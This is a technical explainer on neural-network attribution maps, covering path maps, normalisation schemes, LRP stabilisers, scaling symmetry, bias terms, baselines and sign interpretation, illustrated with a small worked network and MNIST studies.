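The path maps of all the neurons in a layer sum to the full gradient × input map, provided no connection skips that layer. If some do, the paths that bypass the layer need a separate map. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses this construction for groups of hidden units. It states that the pixel entries sum to the contribution, but this omits the bias share, which for h1 is the difference between 6 and 3. Unlike a path map, Captum's NeuronConductance averages over a range of inputs between a baseline and the image.

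### Reading a neuron's role from its outgoing weights

Yerrapati and colleagues infer the roles of hidden neurons in their MNIST network without calculating contributions. To picture what a neuron responds to, they average the training images that turn it on and subtract the average of those that leave it off. To find its role, they plot a heatmap of the weights from the hidden neurons to the ten digits, treating positive weights as evidence for a digit and negative weights as evidence against it. On this reading, neuron 3 strongly supports the digit 3 and neuron 8 opposes it. Some of the strongest negative weights go from neurons 1, 4 and 5 to the digit 6. They conclude that the classifier "does not rely on any single hidden neuron".

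For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the outgoing weight to a class is exactly the amount that class's logit changes per unit of the neuron's activation. The difference between its weights to two classes is the change in the margin between them per unit of activation.

The sign of one weight is less informative, because the neuron's effect on the margin depends on how that weight compares with its weights to the other classes. For example, h3 has a weight of +1 to A and +4 to B, so each unit of its activation moves the margin 3 units towards B, even though the weight to A would look like support for A in a heatmap.

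If neurons 1, 4 and 5 are inactive on images of a 6, their strong negative weights contribute nothing to the recognition of 6s. They would instead stop the network from labelling other digits as 6. We need the neurons' activations on images of each digit to tell whether they help recognize 6s or prevent false 6s.

Even the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h1 by 10 makes its activation ten times larger on every image. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10, to 0.3 and −0.1, cancels the change, so the network's outputs stay the same and h1 still contributes 3 and −1. But in a heatmap of the outgoing weights, h1 would now look like the weakest of the three neurons.

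The claim about reliance on single neurons has to be tested by removing neurons, and Yerrapati and colleagues report no such test. A heatmap showing large weights spread over many neurons can't replace that test. In the small network, for example, all three neurons have nonzero weights to both classes, but removing h1 leaves the classes tied at 3 on x.

To look for such cases, Bullinaria divides a contribution by the sum of all contributions to the same output, including the bias. If the ratio is above 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the total. For h1 and the margin, the ratio is 4 / 4 = 1, so removing h1 produces a tie. In a simple test model with the fewest hidden units that could do the task, every input pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1. Such patterns disappeared only in larger networks, for example those with more than 150 hidden units.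 For a network that reads words aloud, Bullinaria used 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needed, so that losing any one of them would matter little.

Yerrapati and colleagues trained a network with only 16 neurons in its last hidden layer, so the network could well depend on single neurons for some images. One pass through the 10,000 test images would be enough to calculate every contribution from that layer, producing 1.6 million numbers (16 neurons × 10 digits × 10,000 images). Averaging these contributions separately for images of each digit would show which neurons support or oppose a digit in practice.

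A removal test would show whether accuracy depends on any one neuron. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this kind of test to small MNIST networks with one hidden layer. It sets hidden neurons to zero in many combinations and compares the network's accuracy on each digit with and without a given neuron. It calls the average difference the neuron's "causal contribution", which measures an effect on accuracy, not a share of a logit.

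## Normalising maps so that they can be compared

On the image x, the product map of h1 has entries between −1 and 2, and that of h2 between −1 and 0.5. The ranges can differ far more between neurons in larger networks. Researchers therefore usually rescale, or normalise, maps before averaging them or drawing them side by side. Each method keeps only some comparisons meaningful.

### Scaling one map at a time

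Applied to the product map of h1, the common rules give:

| Scaling | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest absolute value | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Root mean square | 1.63 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Min-max | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Positive and negative parts separately | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

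Dividing by the largest absolute value, here 2, leaves zero in place and preserves every ratio within the map. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) scales its heatmaps this way. The strongest pixel always becomes 1 or −1, so the rule is good for checking whether two neurons respond to the same pixels. However, it removes any difference in strength between the maps, and a single extreme pixel can make the rest of a map look blank.

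Dividing by the sum of absolute values, here 4, turns the entries into shares. The first pixel accounts for half of the total push on z1, counting both directions. The shares shrink as the number of inked pixels grows, so maps of heavily inked digits look fainter. In a map with 100 equal entries, each would be 0.01 after this scaling but 1 after scaling by the largest value.

The root mean square also uses every entry. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, base their scaling on the second moment, the average of the squared entries. They needed it to compare maps made before and after randomising some of a network's weights. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) averages maps from several attribution methods, where large values from one method would otherwise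 outweigh small values from another. One rule it tries is the z-score, which subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For h1 the z-scores are (1.34, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45). The blank third pixel now seems to have lowered z1, and the first two pixels seem equally strong.

Min-max scaling subtracts a map's smallest entry and divides by the range, so for h1 the second pixel becomes 0 and the blank third pixel becomes 0.33. This keeps the order of the pixels but loses their signs, which is also the fault of a colour scale that runs from a map's smallest entry to its largest. Min-max is the default in Zennit, a library of attribution methods, although Zennit's *Visualizing Results* page recommends a scale centred on zero for signed maps.

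Min-max scaling does less harm to maps that have no negative entries. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that compares signed and unsigned attribution methods on 1,000 images, takes absolute values before scaling. For h1 this gives (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows where the effects were strong but not their direction. If every pixel had some effect, scaling would still set the weakest to 0. Zennit's documentation suggests fixing the lower limit at zero to prevent this.

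The last rule in the table divides positive entries by the largest positive value and negative entries by the size of the most negative one. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to draw MNIST maps from a Tsetlin machine, a classifier built from logical rules instead of neurons. *AttributionLab* (2023) applies the same rule to maps of neural networks. The rule keeps the signs and makes faint negative regions visible, but positive and negative entries are no longer on the same scale. In the map of h1, the second pixel looks as strong as the first, although its effect was half as large.

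Scaling positive and negative values separately can reverse the sign of a map's total. On the image (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0), the product map of h2 is (−0.25, −0.25, 1, 0), so the pixels together raise z2 by 0.5. The scaled map is (−1, −1, 1, 0), which sums to −1. If a rule instead divides the whole map by one number, a reader can multiply by that number to recover the true total.

### One scale for several maps

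To compare strength, several maps have to share a divisor. The largest entry in the three pre-activation maps for x is 2:

| Neuron | Product map | Divided by its own largest value | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (2, −1, 0, 1) | (1, −0.5, 0, 0.5) | (1, −0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| h2 | (−1, −1, 0, 0.5) | (−1, −1, 0, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.25) |
| h3 | (1, 1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) |

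Only the shared divisor shows that the pixels had a stronger effect on h1 than on the other two neurons. However, it makes weak maps pale, and a very weak one could look blank.

A shared scale is also useful for comparing one neuron's maps across many images. On the faint image (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), the product map of h1 is (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0). Dividing this map by its own largest value gives (1, −0.5, 0, 0), which makes the first two pixels look exactly as strong as they do for x. Bach and colleagues warn that when an image contains none of the classes, scaling it separately can make prominent what would otherwise look like noise. They found that using one maximum for a whole set of images could better reflect the classifier's actual decisions.

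A single maximum still lets one extreme pixel set the scale for the whole set. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) avoids this by pooling all of a feature's map entries over a set of images and choosing two percentiles as cut-offs. It hides entries below the lower cut-off, shows those above the upper one in full, and fades in those in between. This highlights the regions that excite the feature most, but hides the strongest negative entries because they fall below the lower cut-off.

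### Dividing by the pre-activation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Bach and colleagues introduced, uses the neuron's own pre-activation as the divisor. LRP starts with the logit of a class and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a neuron is its relevance, and the neuron's inputs divide it between them:

relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of neuron j

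Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, and zⱼ includes the bias. For h1 on the image x, z1 is 1, so the fractions in brackets equal the product map, (2, −1, 0, 1). The bias's fraction is −1, which brings the total to 1.

Dividing by z causes problems when z is close to zero. If the bias of h1 were −1.9 instead of −1, z1 would be 0.1 and the fractions would be (20, −10, 0, 10), with −19 for the bias. The pixels and their weights are unchanged, so the large numbers come entirely from the small divisor. With a bias of −2.1, z1 would be −0.1 and every sign would flip, giving (−20, 10, 0, −10).

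To remedy this, Bach and colleagues move the divisor away from zero by a small positive number, ε, called a stabiliser. They divide by z + ε when z is zero or positive and by z − ε when it is negative. With ε = 0.1, the divisor in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the fractions shrink to (10, −5, 0, 5). The bias's share is −9.5, so the total is now 0.5 and half of the neuron's relevance is lost. A very large ε would remove nearly all of the relevance.

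They also give a rule that loses no relevance. It divides the positive terms by their own total and the negative terms by theirs, then combines the results using two factors, α and β, that add to 1. In the example, the positive terms sum to 3 and the negative ones, including the bias, to −2.9, so neither divisor is near zero. With α = 2 and β = −1, the fractions are (1.33, −0.34, 0, 0.67). However, the balance between supporting and opposing pixels depends partly on α and β.

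In a ReLU network, the large fractions do not carry through to the final map, because the small z in the divisor cancels the equally small activation. With the bias at −1.9, the activation of h1 is only 0.1, so h1 contributes 0.3 to A, and LRP assigns it a relevance of 0.3. Multiplying the fractions (20, −10, 0, 10) by 0.3 gives (6, −3, 0, 3), which is the path map of h1 to A.

Ancona and colleagues proved the general result that LRP with the ε rule (ε-LRP) equals gradient × input with the ratio h/z in place of each activation function's slope. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. ε-LRP therefore equals gradient × input if all the activation functions are ReLUs, the divisors include the biases, and ε is small enough to ignore.

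With tanh, the two methods give different maps. At z = 1 the ratio is 0.76 and the slope is 0.42, so the entries for h1 are nearly twice as large under ε-LRP. Because tanh is 0 at z = 0, the ratio stays bounded and approaches 1 as z shrinks. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio grows as z shrinks, from about 5 at z = 0.1 to about 50 at z = 0.01. On MNIST classifiers that used the sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU), Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated the attribution on a few pixels and gave no meaningful map. They suspect these large ratios are the cause.

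A non-negligible stabiliser weakens some paths more than others. With ε = 0.1, the path map through h1 loses half its size when z1 is 0.1 but only 9% when z1 is 1. Neurons that are barely active therefore look less important than they do under gradient × input.

Small divisors also cause trouble in practice. In the GitHub discussion *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a Zennit user reported LRP maps of a large image classifier in which a few spots held nearly all the relevance. The user traced the problem to small divisors and noted that the other pixels had nonzero values but were invisible at the plotting scale. A developer concluded that no single fix would suit every network and proposed letting users choose between adding ε to every divisor and raising only the divisors smaller than ε. With ε = 0.5, the second option would raise a divisor of 0.1 to 0.5 and leave a divisor of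 1 unchanged.

### Why the size of a neuron's map is arbitrary

Putting the product maps of different neurons on a shared scale assumes that their sizes are comparable. In a ReLU network they are not, as the earlier rescaling of h1 by a factor of 10 suggests. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls the reason "positive-scaling symmetry", and *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a short proof. For any positive number k:

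1. The numbers kz and z have the same sign, so ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z).
2. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by k changes its pre-activation from z to kz, and therefore its activation from h to kh.
3. Dividing its outgoing weights by k changes each weight v to v/k. The neuron then passes on kh × v/k = hv, exactly as before.

For h1, with k = 10 as before:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
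| Incoming weights | (2, −1, 3, 2) | (20, −10, 30, 20) |
| Bias | −1 | −10 |
| Activation on x | 1 | 10 |
| Weight to A | 3 | 0.3 |
| Product map | (2, −1, 0, 1) | (20, −10, 0, 10) |
| Path map to A | (6, −3, 0, 3) | (6, −3, 0, 3) |

The rescaling makes h1's product map ten times larger, so on a shared scale the largest entry of h2 would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, although neither neuron's effect on any class has changed. Scaling each map by a number taken from that map removes k, but it also removes the difference in strength that the shared scale was meant to show. Path maps avoid this problem because their entries are amounts of a logit. The path maps of different neurons to the same class can therefore go on a shared scale without normalising. One neuron's product maps can also be compared across images, since k multiplies all of them equally.

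The proof relies on the ReLU. A tanh neuron's activation is 0.76 at z = 1 and almost 1 at z = 10, so no single change to its outgoing weights could compensate for the rescaling on every image. A fixed stabiliser also breaks the symmetry. With ε = 0.1, h1 keeps 91% of its relevance before the rescaling and 99% after it.

In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how rescaling neurons affects their ranking. He took a small classifier of colour photographs with 256 units in its last hidden layer, multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. He selected the top-ranked half of the units before and after this change, then divided the number of units in both selections by the number in either. Because the rescaling leaves the network's outputs unchanged, this overlap should be 1; by chance it would be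 about 0.33. Ranking by the variance of each unit's activation gave 0.35, and ranking by magnitude gave 0.36. Ranking by the variance multiplied by the sum of the squared outgoing weights gave exactly 1. The rescaling was drastic, so the test shows how badly a ranking can fail, not how badly it fails in a typical trained network.

### Standardising contributions

Asiaee's stable score is the variance of a neuron's contributions, summed over the classes. Contributions, like path maps, do not depend on k, so differences in their size carry information about the network. Standardising removes those differences by giving every contribution a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the inputs. Only the sign of the outgoing weight then affects the result. For example, h1 contributes 3 × h1 to A and −1 × h1 to B. After standardising, the two contributions differ only in sign, although the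 contribution to A originally had three times the standard deviation of the contribution to B.

Shultz and colleagues tested what this does to principal components analysis. They trained three networks on each of three tasks and analysed the contributions with and without standardising. Two of the tasks were the midpoint task described earlier, known as continuous XOR, and the two interlocking spirals. In the other, a network had to decide whether the sum or product of two integers is greater than, less than or equal to a third. The variance figures come from one network per task, and the other two gave similar results:

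| Task | Components without standardising (share of variance) | Components with standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | Answer (44.3%); the two inputs (26.1% and 25.6%) | The same three roles, with the answer in third place |
| Arithmetic comparison | Greater or less (51.1%); addition or multiplication (20.2%); the two integers (10.6% and 7.0%) | Inputs dominate; smaller components share the work of separating answers and operations |
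| Two spirals | x coordinate (40.7%); which spiral (20.7% and 9.8%, together); y coordinate (6.4%) | Symmetry between the spirals, but no separation |

Standardising harmed the analysis least on continuous XOR, where it only moved the answer from the first component to the third. In the arithmetic task, no standardised component isolated the problems whose answer was "equal to". Shultz and Elman had earlier analysed that task using standardised contributions multiplied by the sign of the target. Three components, with 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance, separated the answers and operations only in combination.

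The effect was greatest on the spirals. The networks classified every training point correctly, but the standardised analysis did not show how they distinguished the two spirals. Without standardising, two components separated the spirals except for 11 of the 97 points on each. The largest component varied with the x coordinate rather than the answer, so a component's share of the variance does not measure its importance to the decision.

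These were small networks from one research group, and the researchers judged the clarity of most components by looking at plots. But the loss of the weights follows from the arithmetic and would occur in any network. Standardising is appropriate for finding which neurons rise and fall together, whatever their effect on the output.

### Choosing a scaling

| Question | Scaling to use | What it spoils or risks |
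|---|---|---|
| Which pixels had the most effect on this neuron? | Largest absolute value | Comparisons of strength between maps |
| What share of the total push came from each pixel? | Sum of absolute values | Comparisons of strength; heavily inked images look faint |
| Where are the strongest pixels on each side, even if one side is faint? | Positive and negative parts separately | Comparisons between positive and negative entries |
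| Where were the effects strong, whatever their direction? | Absolute values, then the largest value | The sign |
| On which images did the pixels push this neuron hardest? | One scale for all of the neuron's maps | Weak maps may look blank |
| Which neuron did most for a class, and through which pixels? | Unscaled path maps with one colour scale | Weak paths may look blank |
| How does a neuron's relevance divide among its inputs? | Division by z, with a stabiliser | Unstable near z = 0; the stabiliser absorbs some relevance |
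| Which contributions vary most across inputs? | Unstandardised contributions | Small but consistent patterns are harder to see |

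## Accounting for the bias term

On the image x, the product map of h2 is (−1, −1, 0, 0.5). Together the pixels lower the neuron's pre-activation by 1.5, but its bias of 3 keeps it on, with an activation of 1.5. The map leaves out the bias because it isn't tied to any pixel. Someone who saw only the map would see mostly blue and might conclude that h2 was off.

On a blank image, the map of h2 is empty, but the neuron's activation is 3, twice its value on x. The neuron is active by default, and the ink in x reduces its activation. The map correctly shows the effect of the pixels, but it doesn't show the activation the neuron has without them.

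### The constant-shift argument

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed that a map can change completely when the pixels are encoded differently, even if the network gives the same answers. Suppose a program adds a fixed list of numbers, m, to the pixels of every image. Changing the neuron's bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift, where w·m stands for the sum of the products of the weights and the shifts:

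w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The neuron's pre-activation stays the same on every image. If every first-layer neuron gets this correction, all the later layers and the logits stay the same too. The weights haven't changed, so the gradients are also the same.

In the small network, subtracting 1 from every pixel moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], so white becomes −1 and black becomes 0. The weights of h1 add up to 6, so its bias has to rise by 6:

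| Encoding | Image | Bias of h1 | z1 | Product map of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | (2, −1, 0, 1) |
| −1 to 0 | (0, 0, −1, −0.5) | 5 | 1 | (0, 0, −3, −1) |

The two black pixels now have entries of zero, the blank pixel has the largest entry, and the grey pixel appears to lower z1 instead of raising it. A neuron's map can change even when its bias doesn't. The weights of h3 add up to zero, so its bias stays at −1.5, but its map changes from (1, 1, 0, −1) to (0, 0, 0, 1).

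Kindermans and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%. They made a second copy for images encoded from −1 to 0, with corrected biases in the first layer, and compared the maps from the two copies:

| Method | Did the map change? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | No |
| Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which look for patterns that excite neurons | No |
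| Gradient × input | Yes |
| LRP | Yes |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero image | Yes |
| Integrated gradients from an image filled with the lowest pixel value | No |
| PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from how the data vary | No |

Integrated gradients passed the test when its baseline was the lowest pixel value, because that value moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. This baseline doesn't help when the shift differs from pixel to pixel. When a checkerboard was added to every image and the biases were corrected to compensate, the checkerboard appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients.

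They could also choose the picture in advance. To give pixel i an entry of sᵢ under gradient × input, the shift has to be:

mᵢ = sᵢ / (slope for pixel i) − xᵢ

For example, a shift of (−1, −1, 1, −0.5) and a bias of −2 give h1 the map (0, 0, 3, 0) on the image x. The only nonzero value is now on the one pixel that had no ink, although z1 is still 1. For the MNIST network, they used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, keeping every value between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from every attribution method tested except PatternAttribution.

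A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit. The researchers point out that a similar change to a sound or text model, whether deliberate or accidental, would be much harder to spot. An accidental change is plausible because many training programs subtract the average pixel value from every image before the network receives it.

Both maps of h1 are arithmetically correct, but they use different baselines. The baseline of a product map is always the image whose pixels are all encoded as zero, even if nobody chose it. Zero means no ink in the first encoding and solid ink in the second.

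### Listing the bias separately

The simplest remedy is to print the bias next to the map. For h2, that gives (−1, −1, 0, 0.5) for the pixels and 3 for the bias, which total 1.5. The total now includes every contribution, but the split between pixels and bias still depends on the encoding. In the first encoding, the pixels contribute 2 to z1 and the bias contributes −1. In the second, they contribute −4 and 5.

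For a logit, the separate entry is the sum of the bias shares in its path maps. For A on x, this sum is 3. Dimming the first pixel to 0.25 switches off h1, which raises the sum to 6. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret warn against treating the biases of a network with hidden layers as one constant offset.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, measured how much this entry reveals about the class. They split every logit into a part from the pixels and a part from the biases, then classified test images using only one part. They used two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing:

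| Data set | Classes | Both parts | Pixel part only | Bias part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

Guessing would give about 10%, 1% and 10%. The bias part does better than guessing because the image determines which neurons are on, and therefore which biases count. The two parts can also favor different classes. On x, the pixels contribute 3 to A and −5 to B, while the biases contribute 3 to A and 7 to B, so the biases alone would give B.

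### Measuring from a chosen baseline

Another remedy is to choose the baseline openly, as Captum allows, and multiply each weight by the pixel's distance from it. The entries add up to the difference between the neuron's pre-activation on the image and on the baseline. The bias is part of both pre-activations, so it cancels. For h1 on the image x:

| Baseline | z1 on the baseline | Map | Sum of the map |
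|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere (blank) | −1 | (2, −1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 everywhere (mid-grey) | 2 | (1, −0.5, −1.5, 0) | −1 |
| 1 everywhere (black) | 5 | (0, 0, −3, −1) | −4 |

In each row, the second and last columns add up to 1, the value of z1 on x. The bottom row is the same map that the re-encoded network produced.

A baseline solves the constant-shift problem if it goes through the same preprocessing as the image. Both then contain the shift m, so subtracting the baseline from the image cancels it. The average training image would pass even the checkerboard test, because the checkerboard would be part of the average. The flat image of lowest pixel values failed because a single value can't match a shift that varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues agree that normalising the data to counter the shift would have protected many of the methods, but they warn that it might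 not protect them against other transformations.

The drawback is that researchers have to choose a baseline. Depending on their choice, the fourth pixel in the table raises z1, lowers it or has no effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that this dependence is a fault only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present their map as the only correct one. Its reporting checklist therefore includes the baseline.

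The survey also calls an all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, because dark pixels can themselves be features, and recommends a blurred or average image instead. That advice is less compelling for handwritten digits, where a blank page naturally represents the absence of ink. But with an all-zero baseline, the map misses the empty centre of a 0, as any product map does. The average digit has some ink in the centre, so using it as the baseline would show the effect of leaving the centre empty.

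A baseline also leaves its own score unexplained. In the small network, the blank image gives A and B a logit of 6 each, all of it from the bias of h2. On x the logit of A is again 6, so a complete map measured from the blank image has to sum to zero, even though the network predicts A. The margin is a better target here because it rises from 0 on the blank image to 4 on x. (Neurons can switch on or off between the baseline and the image, so an exact map of a logit or margin needs a method that follows those changes, such as integrated gradients.)

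### Spreading the bias over the pixels

Wang and colleagues propose dividing the bias among the pixels. Their method, bias backpropagation, works backwards from the output. At each layer it combines the bias passed down from above with the layer's own, then divides the total among the layer's inputs. The final map has one entry per pixel, and the entries sum to the bias part of the logit.

They offer three rules for the division. One treats the bias as compensation for the products. If the bias is positive, most of it goes to the pixels with the most negative products, and if it is negative, most goes to those with the most positive products. Pixels with a product of zero get nothing. In symbols, with b as the bias:

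share of pixel i = exp(sᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over the pixels with nonzero products)

Here sᵢ is the pixel's product with its sign reversed if b is positive, and the unchanged product if b is negative. The temperature, T, controls how unevenly the rule divides the bias, and they set it to 1. For h2 the rule gives:

| Temperature | Bias of 3 divided among the pixels | Products plus bias |
|---|---|---|
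| Close to 0 | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| 1 | (1.35, 1.35, 0, 0.30) | (0.35, 0.35, 0, 0.80) |
| Very large | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1.5) |

All three combined maps sum to 1.5, the correct pre-activation, but none of them shows that ink in the first two pixels lowers h2. Blanking the first pixel would raise z2 by 1, but its entry at a temperature of 1 suggests a small fall. Keeping the bias map separate from the product map avoids this error, though a reader still has to remember that the bias map doesn't predict what would happen if a pixel changed.

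The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explains that infinitely many maps satisfy completeness, because a map has one unknown for each input and completeness supplies only one equation.

*Bias Also Matters* gives mixed evidence for its method. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 55–59% of the strongest tenth of pixels in the bias maps were missing from the gradient's map. This shows that the two kinds of map differ, but not that the extra pixels matter to the network. A more informative test, on MNIST, masks pixels according to the difference between the maps for two digits, then checks whether the network's output shifts from one digit towards the other. The bias maps did about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference input.

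### Giving the biases their own map

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no map with one number per pixel can meet two requirements at once. First, the map shouldn't change as long as the image stays in a region where the network follows the same linear formula. Second, the map and the image together should be enough to calculate the network's output.

The pre-activation of h1 depends on four weights and a bias, but a four-pixel map holds only four numbers. The weight image meets the first requirement but not the second, because a neuron with the same weights and a bias of −5 would have the same image.

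Their solution is to keep a separate term for every bias. They call the result the full-gradient decomposition:

logit = sum of (pixel × slope for that pixel) + sum of (bias × slope for that bias)

The proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases, so the scaling argument for bias-free ReLU networks applies to the longer list of inputs. In the small network, the bias terms for a logit are the bias shares of its path maps.

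With a curved activation function, the pixel terms and the bias term, each scaled by the slope, don't add up to the neuron's activation. The difference is called an implicit bias. If h1 used tanh, its pixel terms would sum to 0.84 and its bias term would be −0.42, for a total of 0.42. Its activation would be 0.76, so the implicit bias would be 0.34.

These terms form a picture only if the neurons have positions. Neurons in a convolutional network have positions because the network applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image, so each bias has one term per place. Srinivas and Fleuret combine the pixel and bias terms into a single map, called FullGrad. They take the absolute values of the pixel terms and of each set of bias terms, rescale each result to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the results. In a fully connected network, such as the small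 MNIST classifiers described here, the hidden neurons have no positions, so the bias terms remain a list.

FullGrad is exactly complete only before its terms are processed, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as exactly complete without that condition. Processing removes the signs and scales each set of terms separately, so the map no longer sums to the logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret call it approximate. When they tried to turn an MNIST 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, a version that kept the signs did better than one that used absolute values. The processed version did better on photographs, where the tests measured how well a map found important regions, regardless of the direction of their effect.

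### Removing the biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, gradient × input is complete without any of these remedies. Grabska-Barwińska tested whether completeness improves the maps. She first set all the biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them. Most of the modern networks stopped working, but six older ones were largely unharmed, and in five of those accuracy fell by no more than 1%. Their logits shrank by a roughly constant factor, which made the networks less confident but mostly kept the classes in the same order.

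The six survivors were the only networks in the survey without batch normalisation. This step subtracts a neuron's average value from its current value, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The subtraction and the shift together act as a bias:

effective bias = shift − scale × average / standard deviation

Suppose a neuron's values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and batch normalisation uses a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The normalised values centre on 0. Without the effective bias of −5, they would centre on 5, and a ReLU that blocked about half of them would let nearly all through. Srinivas and Fleuret found that hidden biases like this one are often much larger than the explicit ones, so a bias share that omits them can be badly wrong.

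Despite the collapse, such networks can work without biases. Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced the biases of two networks to zero while training them to reproduce their original outputs. VGG-16, which doesn't use batch normalisation, recovered fully, and ResNet-50, which does, kept more than 99% of its performance.

She then compared the maps with and without biases. In VGG-16 they hardly changed. In ResNet-50, the original maps for a photograph of a gazelle had negative totals at many layers, although the gazelle's logit was 18.3. Without biases, the map at every layer summed to exactly 20.2, the new logit, and large regions no longer switched sign from layer to layer. She suspects that biases let a ReLU network pass on the same information with either sign.

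To judge the maps, she removed the pixels they marked as least important until the network changed its answer, then compared the result with that from a map borrowed from a different image. A good map should allow much more of the image to be removed than a borrowed one. Removing the biases improved ResNet-50's signed maps at most layers, but not at the top two, which produced the best maps. Maps of absolute values improved little at any layer. She bases her view that completeness is not essential on these results.

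Her result is strongest for maps that locate important regions, but her data suggest that removing the biases helped maps that show whether a region counts for or against a class. She also found that maps of hidden activations located the important regions better than maps of bias terms at every layer of VGG-16. She therefore attributes FullGrad's success to combining many layers rather than to its treatment of biases.

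*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a theoretical reason not to expect much from completeness. It combines completeness with two other common requirements, sensitivity and linearity. Sensitivity concerns whether the map reflects which inputs affect the output, and linearity requires the map of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their maps. For a smooth model, any method that meets all three requirements produces gradient × input plus a remainder, which is zero for a linear model. Such methods may therefore share the known faults of gradient × input, including a tendency to highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

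Training without biases from the start usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. Accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points lower without biases. In the experiments of Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, the drop was about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST.

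These small losses are compatible with the finding that the bias part alone can classify many images, because a network trained with biases uses them, while one trained without them can learn to classify images another way. Setting the biases of the small network to zero gives A = 7 and B = 2 on x, so the prediction stays the same. But h2 is now off and h3 is on, so a map from the altered network would be a poor guide to how the original one reached its answer.

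Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their approach still has a baseline, the all-zero image. This is a natural neutral point because a bias-free ReLU network gives every class a logit of zero on it. But pixels close to zero tend to get small attributions, however much they affect the network's output.

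## Reading the sign of a map

In the product map of h1, red means that a pixel's value multiplied by its weight is positive. A red pixel does not necessarily contain ink or support the predicted class.

### Ink, missing ink and the sign of a product

When pixels run from 0 to 1, every nonzero entry has the sign of its weight. Many training programs standardise the pixels instead, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A blank pixel then has a negative value, so a negative weight gives it a positive entry.

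If the image (1, 0, 0, 0.5) is standardised using an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, its pixels become (1, −1, −1, 0). To keep h1 working as before, its weights have to be halved to (1, −0.5, 1.5, 1) and its bias raised from −1 to 2. The product map is then (1, 0.5, −1.5, 0), and adding the bias to the sum of its entries gives a z1 of 2, the same as without standardising.

The second and third pixels are both blank, but their entries have opposite signs. Ink in the second pixel would have lowered h1, so its absence counts in the neuron's favour. Ink in the third would have raised h1, so its absence counts against. There are four cases in all:

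| Pixel compared with the average | Weight | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | Positive | Positive | Ink that raises the neuron |
| Lighter | Negative | Positive | No ink where ink would lower the neuron |
| Darker | Negative | Negative | Ink that lowers the neuron |
| Lighter | Positive | Negative | No ink where ink would raise the neuron |

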